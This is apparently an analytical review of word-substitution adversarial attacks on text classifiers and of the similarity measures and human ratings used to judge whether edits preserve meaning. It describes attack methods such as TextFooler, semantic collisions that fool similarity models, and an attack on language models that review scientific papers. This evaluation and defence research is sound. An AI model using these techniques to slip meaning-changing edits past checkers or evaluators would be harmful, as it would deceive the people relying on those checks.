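To compare measures, Morris runs two attacks for each one. The first is an ordinary attack on a classifier that replaces words with WordNet synonyms, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's output. The edited text must score at least ε on the measure being tested. Each success counts as a first-order example.

The second attack targets the measure instead of the classifier. It replaces words with WordNet antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity score stays at or above the threshold ε. Morris reasons that three antonyms almost certainly change the meaning, so a good measure should score the result below ε. Because acceptable edits are rare, the attack uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once.

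Both attacks use the language model GPT-2 to reject replacement words that are much less likely than the originals, and neither may change a stop word or change the same word twice. The measures compare whole texts rather than the 15-word window that TextFooler uses.

Morris repeats both attacks at many thresholds, from 0.75 to 1 in most cases, and plots the success rate of the first against that of the second. He calls the result the constraint robustness curve. It resembles the curves that researchers use to judge any yes-or-no test, with first-order examples as the true positives and second-order examples as the false positives. To summarise it in one number, he divides the area under the curve by the largest possible area:

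ACCS = area / (m₁ × m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the highest success rates of the two attacks. (The letters stand for Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic.) In his illustration the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so ACCS is 0.105/0.21 = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that, as the threshold loosens, the synonym attack reaches its full success rate before a single antonym attack succeeds. If the two rates rise in proportion, the score is 0.5.

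Morris tested USE and BERTScore with three victim models on each of three datasets, using 100 texts per attack. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes both contain short extracts from film reviews.

| Dataset | Victim | ACCS for BERTScore | ACCS for USE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| SNLI | ALBERT | 0.569 | 0.678 |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.575 | 0.721 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 0.407 | 0.464 |
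| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.405 | 0.511 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.382 | 0.383 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT | 0.388 | 0.427 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.448 | 0.466 |

USE wins all nine comparisons, and Morris concludes that it is effective as a constraint and that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual". This conclusion is too strong for the film reviews. One of the nine comparisons is nearly a tie, and only one of the 12 film-review scores is above 0.5. On the film-review datasets, the antonym attack generally approached its highest success rate sooner than the synonym attack, whichever measure was used.

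The nine results are also less independent than they look. The antonym attack doesn't use a victim model, so the three rows for each dataset can rest on the same evidence about how easily the measure is fooled.

### Paraphrase tests favour BERTScore

Before running the attacks, Morris compared the two measures on existing pairs of texts. Each score below is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so random guessing would score 0.5.

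| Test | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Synthetic SNLI edits | 0.635 | 0.710 |

QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, some of them duplicates. The non-paraphrases in PAWS share nearly all their words with the original but mean something else, often because the words are in a different order. For the third test, Morris took 1,000 SNLI hypotheses and made ten versions of each, replacing between 10% and 50% of the words with either synonyms or antonyms.

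The last two tests look more like an attack than QQP does, and BERTScore does best on both. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, reports a result in the same direction, with most measures falling almost to chance on PAWS while BERTScore dropped only slightly. In Morris's samples, BERTScore's drop from QQP to PAWS was larger, at about ten points. Someone choosing a filter from these two tests would have picked BERTScore, and a caption in Morris's appendix recommends it on this basis.

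Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones. His antonym attack had to change at least three words, whereas changing half the words of a short SNLI hypothesis may mean changing only two or three. This difference is consistent with his explanation, but he doesn't break the scores down by number of changed words. Rerunning the antonym attack with a minimum of one changed word would test the explanation, since BERTScore should then do better than USE.

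Selection could produce the same reversal even if the measures handled long edits in the same way. For example, an attacker might have 30 invalid edits to try on each text. Filter P wrongly passes 5% of invalid edits, scattered at random. Filter Q wrongly passes 10%, but all its errors fall in one text out of ten, where it passes everything. P makes half as many of these errors as Q on randomly chosen pairs, but the attacker gets an invalid edit past P in 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% of texts and past Q in only 10%. An attack needs only one error per text, so its success also depends on how the errors are distributed across texts, which an average over ordinary pairs doesn't show.

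The range of thresholds may also matter. Morris observes that BERTScore's values tend to be lower than USE's, so 0.8 on USE might correspond to 0.5 on BERTScore. But he tests no threshold below 0.75 for either measure on SNLI and Rotten Tomatoes, which could leave out much of BERTScore's useful range. The order of the two scores can also reverse. For one spam message, *From Insight to Exploit* reports a BERTScore F1 of 0.83 and a USE cosine of 0.29, though BERTScore's rescaling option may explain the difference.

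### What the curve counts as valid

The larger weakness of ACCS is that nobody read its true positives, the edits that Morris counts as first-order examples. He counts them because the new words came from WordNet's synonym lists, the text passed the filters and the victim model's answer changed. His attack doesn't check word senses, and about three quarters of the WordNet swaps that Chiang and Lee examined in PWWS's attacks used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. GPT-2 probably removes some wrong-sense swaps from Morris's attack, but it tests only fluency.

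ACCS can penalise a measure for correctly judging which edits preserve meaning. Suppose only a quarter of the successful synonym attacks do. A perfect measure would accept those at a strict threshold and give all other edits, both wrong-sense synonyms and antonyms, the same low score. Its curve would start a quarter of the way up and run straight to the top corner, for an ACCS of (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. That is lower than the 0.730 USE scored on SNLI with BERT as the victim. A measure that rejected every antonym but accepted every wrong-sense synonym would score 1, the maximum.

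The set of false positives is incomplete too, because the second attack uses only antonyms. A measure gets no penalty for accepting "urge" in place of "recommend", or one country in place of another. If a text doesn't contain three words with suitable antonyms, the attack fails no matter how poor the measure is.

Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones, but this is weak evidence for his suggestion that most successful attacks may be valid. The two rates come from different attacks with different word lists, and one attack has to change three words while the other can stop after one. People have to read an attack's output to determine what share of it is valid.

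Morris shows that a search can find clear reversals of meaning that USE and BERTScore accept. Chiang and Lee instead drew their replacements at random, so their results describe USE's usual behaviour.

### Attacks on the measures themselves

A search that doesn't have to stay near the original wording can find much larger errors. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) look for texts that are unrelated to an input but that a model scores as similar to it. They start with a blend of all possible words at each position, adjust the blend in the direction that most raises the similarity score, and then search for real words that keep the score high. They repeat this until the score stops improving. The attacker needs full access to the similarity model.

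On Quora questions, the model classified the resulting texts as paraphrases with an average confidence of 97%. The supposed paraphrase of a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer began "Pay off your mortgage" and continued with unconnected words. In document search, inserting such text moved irrelevant documents from a median rank of 1,000 to around 10.

A fluency filter would catch most gibberish, so Song and colleagues also built versions that include a language model's score in the search. One fills part of the text with very common words, because language models assign high probability to repetitions of these. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that random strings of the ten most frequent four-token sequences in Wikipedia text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 4.5, against 25.6 for real paragraphs. By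 this measure, the random strings were far more fluent.

Training a model against a measure is another kind of search. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) describes translation models trained to maximise BLEURT, a learned measure that compares a translation with a human reference. The training produced single sentences that scored highly against any reference. One remedy the paper explores is combining several measures. In the 30-candidate example, two filters with independent errors would pass 0.81 valid and 0.29 invalid candidates, raising the valid share from 24% to 74%. If both filters made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 24%. TextFooler's two filters are both prone to passing wrong-sense synonyms, so their errors are not independent.

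Measures can also penalise an edit too heavily. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, 2023) reports word substitutions that BERTScore and two learned measures over-penalise. In one case the edit lowered BERTScore by 0.27 relative to the unedited translation but by 0.40 relative to a human one. Inside an attack, this error only removes candidate edits, and the search moves on to the next word. The victim model then looks more robust than it is, whereas wrongly accepted edits make it look less robust.

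Researchers still use these scores as proof that edits preserve meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that review scientific papers, ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the papers' text and reports BERTScores above 0.98. Based on those scores, it describes most of the changes as "subtle and semantically faithful". By BERTScore's formula, a text with a tenth of its words replaced scores 0.98 if the unchanged words keep their vectors and each new word has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one. An antonym could have a cosine that high, and *From Insight to Exploit* warns that swapping an adjective for its opposite could deceive a checker based on BERTScore.

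## Human judgements of meaning, and the thresholds they imply

Jin and colleagues asked people how similar TextFooler's edited film reviews were to the originals, and the average rating was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues asked whether TextFooler's edits preserved the original meaning, and the average rating was 3.28 out of 5, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". This disagreement also matters for the automatic measures, because researchers use human ratings to set similarity thresholds.

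### Two verdicts on TextFooler

Jin and colleagues sampled 100 film reviews from an attack on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and 100 SNLI sentences from an attack on BERT. Two native English speakers compared each edited text with its original and rated the pair similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI sentences. An average of 0.91 means that at least 82% of the ratings were "similar", even if all the others were "ambiguous". The judges also classified the texts, and their labels for the original and edited versions matched for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI sentences.

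The same paper lists some of the attack's mistakes. In one, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", which uses the wrong sense of "show". In another, "a kid is running" could become "a girl is running". This would rarely matter in a film review, but it changes the correct answer when the task is to decide whether the sentence follows from one about a kid.

Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset. Crowdworkers saw the two texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.41 on full-length film reviews, 3.37 on short review extracts and 3.05 on Yelp reviews of businesses. GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues propose a minimum score of 4 for an edit.

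On a scale from 0 to 1, TextFooler's 3.28 becomes 0.57 and GeneticAttack's 2.70 becomes 0.43. A three-way choice and a five-point scale aren't strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.91. On average, only about five of the ten crowdworkers picked the most popular answer for a given text.

### How the question and the display change the answer

Morris and colleagues argue that asking raters whether two texts are "similar" can produce high scores even when the meaning has changed. "The plot was clever" and "The plot was stupid" have the same length, topic and grammar, so a rater can reasonably call them similar. The crowdsourcing site they used offers a ready-made form that asks for "semantic similarity", and they argue that this wording benefits word-substitution attacks because the original and edited texts share so many words.

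Ratings may also depend on the length of the texts and how they are displayed. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, suggest that workers who compare two long documents won't look for the few words that differ, and will simply agree that the documents are similar. If the changed words are highlighted, workers don't have to search for them. When Morris and colleagues collected ratings with highlighting, length made no obvious difference, and reviews of about 215 words scored almost the same as extracts of about 20.

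Highlighting could also lower the ratings by drawing attention to a word a reader might have passed over. Highlighting is appropriate for judging whether an edit preserved the meaning, but less so for predicting whether someone who sees only the edited text would notice anything.

These explanations are plausible, but neither group reports a test in which raters answered both questions about the same texts. The studies also differed in their raters and in the models attacked. Jin and colleagues used two university-educated volunteers who had passed a trial batch, and their film reviews came from an attack on an LSTM, a weaker victim model than BERT. TextFooler changed 14.9% of the words in reviews to fool the LSTM and 16.7% to fool BERT. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording of the questions alone.

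Asking people directly whether an edit preserves meaning can still produce unreliable answers. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They may have been judging whether both words fit the sentence. The researchers added a note explaining the difference between fitting a sentence and preserving its meaning, mixed in test pairs such as "good"/"bad" and "sofa"/"couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to these pairs.

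### Swaps with and without their sentence

Hauser and colleagues then collected ratings for single word swaps from four attacks on BERT, using AG-News items and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 swaps inside an 11-word fragment of the text. Workers rated their agreement that the swap preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

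| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree", so workers rejected most swaps from every attack, whether or not they saw the context.

Context changed ratings most for PWWS, most of whose synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word. TextFooler's average rating also fell, but workers approved nearly the same share of its swaps. Someone who sees only "recommend" and "urge" can think of a sentence in which the swap works, so ratings of isolated pairs miss the same errors as context-free measures.

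The two attacks that use BERT scored slightly higher in context, as expected, since they choose words to fit the text, but their ratings were still between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree" or lower. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks (0.936 in the version tested, compared with 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.2 for BERT-Attack) and the lowest ratings.

The two conditions used different swaps, so some of these changes could be chance. Hauser and colleagues don't report how much the ratings varied. If the standard deviation was about 1.3, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.18 between two sets of 100. PWWS's drop of 1.13 is far larger. TextFooler's drop of 0.41 is probably real, but the small rises for BERT-Attack and BAE could be chance.

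### From single swaps to whole attacks

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call the whole attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

p(valid) ≈ Σ_i p(i) · pⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and p is the share of single swaps that score at least 5 in context. For TextFooler, p is 0.24. An attack with one swap is then valid 24% of the time, one with two swaps 5.8%, and one with three swaps 1.4%. For ten swaps, the chance is less than one in a million.

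The estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

Almost all of the 4% comes from attacks that change only one or two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, such attacks made up 11% of the successful ones on AG-News and 26% on Yelp. Even if all of these had changed only one word, they would have contributed only 2.6 and 6.2 percentage points.

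The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues argue that it still overestimates the chance that all the swaps are valid, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. They also point out that most of the attacks choose their last swap for its high sentence similarity, so it tends to be better than the earlier ones. Suppose the first of two swaps has an 8% chance of being valid and the last has 40%. The chance that both are valid is 3.2%, less than the 5.8% obtained by using the average chance, 24%, for each.

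But Hauser and colleagues' second argument that the formula overcounts valid attacks implies the opposite for attacks that change one word. The only swap in such an attack is also the last, so it probably has an above-average chance of being valid. These attacks contribute most of the estimate, so the formula may undercount valid attacks.

The formula also underestimates the share of valid attacks because some texts contain words with good synonyms and others don't. If half of the texts had a valid share of 0.48 and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.24, but 5.5% of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. In general, the mean of pⁱ over a set of texts is at least as large as the i-th power of the mean of p.

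In the most extreme case, every swap would be valid in 24% of the texts and no swap would be valid in the rest. If every attack also changed the same number of words, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The conclusion that most attacks are invalid would still hold, so it is much safer than the figure of 96%. A precise figure would require judgements of whole edited texts.

### When the label survives and the meaning does not

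The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Participants first classified each text as positive or negative without seeing the original. They later saw other edited texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

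| Attack | Texts given the correct original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of GeneticAttack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | – |

It is tempting to conclude that the attacks changed the correct label of 28% of the texts. But people also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unedited ones. If they made such mistakes equally often on edited texts, the attacks reversed the label in about 22% of cases overall, in 43% for BAE and in only 4% for TextFooler. (BAE's 55.4% is close to guessing, so some of its texts may have been unclear rather than reversed.)

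TextFooler's edits rarely changed the sentiment but often changed the meaning. The average rating for meaning preservation was halfway between "somehow" preserved and "almost" preserved. A negative review can stay negative when an edit changes what it complains about, so a classifier that changes its prediction on such a text has still made an error.

The ranking of the attacks differs between studies. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler preserved meaning better than GeneticAttack, and suggested that USE was the reason. Dyrmishi and colleagues found the opposite for a faster version of GeneticAttack, which uses the fixed word lists of Jia and colleagues and so can't drift as far in meaning as the original attack. Their survey also spread its examples evenly over different amounts of editing, up to 40% of the words for TextFooler but only 20% for the faster GeneticAttack. This gave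 GeneticAttack an advantage, since meaning suffered as more words changed.

Comparisons between attacks are fairer when each attack reduces the victim model's accuracy to a similar level. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) adjusted several attacks to meet this condition in *Elephant in the Room*, then asked people whether the edited text was a good paraphrase, how natural it read and what sentiment it expressed. Of the three attacks rated on Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. The other two, HotFlip and TYC, used ordinary GloVe vectors instead of counter-fitted ones.

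Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the text. This was most evident in the short Yelp reviews, where a single word such as "awful" often expresses the whole opinion.

### Thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues also used ratings to find thresholds at which people would accept the edits. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. After grouping the pairs by the cosine of their counter-fitted vectors, they chose 0.9 as the minimum cosine. This allows an angle of up to about 26° between the vectors, compared with 60° for a minimum of 0.5.

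With that limit in place, Morris and colleagues ran the attack at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, collected ratings for 100 examples at each, and chose 0.98. They measured cosine similarity with a BERT encoder fine-tuned for similarity, so 0.98 can't be compared directly with TextFooler's USE threshold of 0.878. They applied these two limits and LanguageTool's grammar check to TextFooler and called the stricter version TFAdjusted.

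The raters who set the word threshold judged words without seeing them in sentences. PWWS's results suggest that people overrate similarity when they do this, at least when a word has several senses.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
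| Rotten Tomatoes extracts | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to about 4, and the success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. (MultiNLI is a collection like SNLI with more varied text.) The two columns of ratings mostly cover different texts, because TFAdjusted failed on most of those TextFooler had changed. On ten randomly chosen film-review extracts, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. In the extract where TFAdjusted succeeded, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits". Elsewhere, the stricter limits prevented TextFooler's change from "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough".

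To see which constraint did the blocking, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Constraints | Yelp | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| No word threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |
| No sentence threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| No grammar checker | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |

The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the ordinary TextFooler, even though every edit had to reach a sentence cosine of 0.98. This is consistent with dilution in long reviews. Among the three review collections, the sentence threshold alone blocked the most attacks in the one with the shortest texts. SNLI doesn't fit this pattern. Its sentences average only eight words, but the attack without a word threshold still succeeded on 69.8% of them.

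These figures show how much each constraint blocks, but not whether it blocks the right edits, since a filter that rejected candidates at random would also lower the success rate. Nobody rated the examples that got through after each constraint was removed.

Looser constraints can also make one attack's search look better than another's. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on Rotten Tomatoes under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search had slightly higher success rates, 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under TFAdjusted's. But it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

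A small change in how an attack applies a similarity threshold can matter as much as the threshold's value. Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's thresholds but compared each edit with the original text instead of the text just before that edit. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG-News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the sentence check from the original attack raised the rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the check had very little effect in its usual form. With the corrected comparison, requiring a word cosine of at least 0.8 and a USE cosine of at least 0.9 lowered the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%.

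### Grammar errors that pass the checker

Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted introduces no grammatical errors, but this result was guaranteed because they used LanguageTool both to filter the edits and to count the errors. Removing the LanguageTool filter from the attack raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset, so the filter rarely stopped an attack that the other constraints would have allowed.

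Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. A sentence with such an error can still be rated about 4, because a reader can usually work out what it means and may well approve it if asked only about meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants said that 40.6% of the edited texts contained grammar errors that the originals didn't have, whereas the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%.

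The same survey reports that people seemed to find grammar errors more often in texts they thought a human had written than in texts they thought a computer had altered, but this result may come from misreading "yes" as "has errors". The question was whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that there were no errors. Participants thought a computer had altered 44.6% of the texts for which the answer was "yes" and 73.0% of those for which it was "no". If these answers refer to the question as it appeared in the questionnaire, bad grammar made people more suspicious, as one would expect.

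### Why scores can follow human approval and still make poor filters

Another objection, from Hauser and colleagues, is that TFAdjusted's strict thresholds discard some swaps that people approved. Morris and colleagues set the thresholds at the values where people agreed on average, but some approved swaps scored lower.

For the 400 swaps that workers had rated in context, Hauser and colleagues plotted the share of valid swaps against each similarity score. The share rose with both the word cosine and the USE cosine. They describe both relationships as strong and take them as support for the measures. Chiang and Lee, by contrast, found that neither score reliably separates synonyms for the sense used in the sentence from synonyms for the word's other senses.

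Both findings can be true because they cover different ranges. The 400 swaps include many unrelated words from BAE and BERT-Attack as well as close neighbours from TextFooler. Suppose that 60 of 100 swaps use unrelated words with a cosine near 0.1, and 2% of these are valid. The other 40 use related words with a cosine near 0.7, and 35% of these are valid. The valid share then rises steeply with the cosine. But if a filter accepts only the related words, about 65% of the swaps it accepts are still invalid, and raising the threshold doesn't help if the valid and invalid ones have the same scores.

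The two studies also define good swaps differently. Other forms of the same word score very high on both measures. Raters asked about meaning may approve them, which would strengthen the relationship that Hauser and colleagues found. Chiang and Lee group them separately from right-sense synonyms, so the same high scores count against the measures.

Xu and colleagues found that USE scores generally agreed with human judgements of how well each attack preserved content. At one matched accuracy level on the short Yelp reviews, the average USE similarity was 0.84 for TextFooler, 0.38 for HotFlip and −0.08 for TYC. BLEU, a score based on shared words, gave TextFooler 88.5 and HotFlip 80.0 out of 100, although people found HotFlip's paraphrases poor. The USE differences are large enough to detect easily, so USE can help to compare whole attacks even if it can't establish whether a particular swap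 is valid.

### People as attackers

An attack with strict constraints may fail often because valid edits that fool the classifier are rare, because its constraints reject those edits, or because its candidate list doesn't contain them. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking people to write the substitutions themselves.

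Forty-three crowdworkers tried to fool RoBERTa on 170 film reviews. They could only replace words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The interface highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and showed its confidence after each attempt. The workers fooled RoBERTa on 48.8% of the reviews. In an earlier exercise without the rules about meaning and grammar, they had succeeded 86% of the time.

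Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. Their ratings matched the original label for 58% of the successful human-written attacks, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for GeneticAttack and 82% for BAE. Many of the workers had evidently fooled the classifier by changing the opinion, despite instructions not to. In most comparisons, the human-written edits weren't significantly more or less natural than the machine-made ones.

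TextFooler's 93% is limited evidence that its edits preserve meaning, because a long review can keep its overall sentiment even when an edit reverses one phrase. In one example, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but raters still gave the full review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. The classifier was therefore wrong to switch to "positive", even though the edit changed what the reviewer said.

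People were much more efficient than the programs. Mozes and colleagues report an average of 10.9 queries for a successful, sentiment-preserving human attack, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO, an attack that uses a dictionary of basic units of meaning. (The count for people leaves out the queries behind the highlighting.)

The words people chose suggest that TFAdjusted's minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 is too strict. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the counter-fitted vectors of old and new words in edits that preserved the sentiment. Converted from the distances they report, the average cosine similarity was 0.53 for people, 0.43 for TextFooler, 0.56 for GeneticAttack, 0.34 for SememePSO and 0.31 for BAE. People's swaps had a standard deviation of 0.19, so 0.9 is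 almost two standard deviations above their average. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, that limit would reject about 97% of the words people chose.

Some of those swaps probably changed the meaning, since the raters checked only the sentiment. The study's vectors may also differ from TFAdjusted's. TextFooler's average of 0.43 is below the minimum of 0.5 in its own code, which would be impossible if the study had used the same vectors as the attack.

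The workers succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, and 58% of those successes kept the sentiment, which implies that they found acceptable edits for roughly 28% of the reviews. TFAdjusted succeeded on 13.9% of reviews from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the victim models and the tests of validity differ, but it also suggests that TFAdjusted misses weaknesses that people can find in about a dozen attempts.

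Weak constraints can also make an attack miss valid edits. TextFooler stops at the first edit that fools the victim model, even if that edit is invalid and a longer search would have found a valid one. Multiplying its success rate by the share of its successful edits that are valid therefore gives a lower limit on how often valid edits exist. On AG-News, the success rate is 85.0%, and Hauser and colleagues estimate that 4% of the edits are valid, which gives a lower limit of about 3.4% if their estimate is right. The true rate could be much higher, and finding it would require a search that continues until people judge an edit valid.

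## Checkers trained or prompted to detect a change of meaning

General-purpose encoders often fail to distinguish "good" from "bad". One remedy is to train a checker on examples of preserved and changed meaning, or to describe the difference in a prompt to a large language model. Such checkers catch plain reversals better than USE does, but they have trouble with smaller changes in meaning.

### An encoder made of classifiers

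*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov) introduces the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE) as a replacement for USE in existing attacks. A classifier that separates positive reviews from negative ones has to treat "good" and "bad" differently, even when they appear in similar contexts. SPE uses the text vectors that such classifiers compute before assigning a label.

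The classifiers are fastText models, which are small and fast. Each one averages learned word vectors into a text vector and predicts the label from that. SPE runs a text S through N classifiers, C_1 to C_N, and averages the results:

e(S) = (1/N) Σ_k C_k(S)

It does the same for the edited text and accepts the edit if the cosine between the two averages is above 0.95.

Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and tested combinations of them on 400 edited sentences that people had rated for Morris and colleagues' study. The best combination had seven classifiers. Two were trained on SNLI and a similar collection called RTE, and one on CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The others were trained to classify sentiment in SST-2 and Yelp, emotions in a collection called CARER, and questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site. Adding more classifiers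 made the results worse. One of the harmful classifiers was trained to tell formal English from slang, a task that doesn't require separating "good" from "bad".

If "This movie is so good" becomes "This movie is so bad", the USE cosine is 0.90 and the SPE cosine is 0.63.

SPE still has some weaknesses of averaged word vectors. In fastText's basic form, a given swap shifts the text vector by the same amount in every text of the same length, so SPE can't distinguish between senses of "recommend". Averaging vectors from seven classifiers adds another problem, because the third coordinate of a sentiment classifier is unrelated to the third coordinate of a Stack Overflow classifier. The dot product of two such averages combines 49 dot products, and only seven of those pair vectors from the same classifier. Joining the seven vectors end to end would avoid this.

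### The real attack success rate

Herel and colleagues used SPE, USE and BERTScore in turn in TextFooler to attack RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. For each combination of measure and dataset, five annotators then rated 100 successful edits from 1 to 4 for whether the two texts had a similar meaning. An edit counted as preserving the meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5. The "real attack success rate" is the ordinary success rate multiplied by the share of rated edits that met this threshold. The table shows that share, calculated from the two published rates, and the real success rate.

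| Dataset | Accepted, USE | Accepted, BERTScore | Accepted, SPE | Real rate, USE | Real rate, BERTScore | Real rate, SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 27% | 29% | 45% | 20.4% | 18.6% | 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 39% | 57% | 70% | 27.0% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 43% | 42% | 69% | 41.5% | 38.9% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 8% | 8% | 42% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 36.7% |

The paper's main claim is that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded because they don't preserve meaning. But with USE as the filter, the annotators rejected even more, 73% of the edits to offensive tweets and 92% of those to Yelp reviews. Even with SPE, they rejected between 30% and 58%. The true shares may be higher, since the annotators judged whether the meaning was "similar", a wording that tends to raise ratings.

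SPE's advantage comes mostly from changing which edits get through, rather than from being much stricter. TextFooler's ordinary success rate was only three to seven percentage points lower with SPE than with USE. TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, succeeded on 8% to 13% of texts with SPE and on less than 3% with USE. The annotators accepted between 55% and 94% of the edits it made with SPE.

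### Meaning or sentiment?

Three of SPE's seven classifiers were trained on sentiment or emotion, and two of the four test datasets are about sentiment. An encoder trained this way could do well on these tests by rejecting edits that reverse an opinion, even if it missed other changes in meaning.

The review results don't rule out familiar training data as the reason for SPE's improvement. One of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, where SPE's advantage is largest, and the SST-2 extracts come from the same body of film reviews as Rotten Tomatoes. The two tweet datasets are a fairer test because none of the classifiers learned to detect hateful or offensive language. On these datasets, SPE raised the share of accepted edits by 18 and 31 points over USE, and by 16 and 13 points over BERTScore. With 100 rated edits in each group, the 13-point gap is a little under two standard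 errors and could be chance. The gains over USE are too large to be chance, so familiar training data can't explain the whole improvement.

Still, a filter that blocked only reversals of opinion would also raise the accepted share. Herel and colleagues give "This movie is so tasty" as an example of an edit that keeps the meaning of "This movie is so good", and its SPE cosine is 0.95. Both words are positive, but "tasty" doesn't mean "good" when applied to a film. A direct test would keep the opinion and change the facts, for example by replacing "pasta" with "soup" in a complaint about a restaurant. The paper reports no such test, so it is unknown how well SPE detects factual changes.

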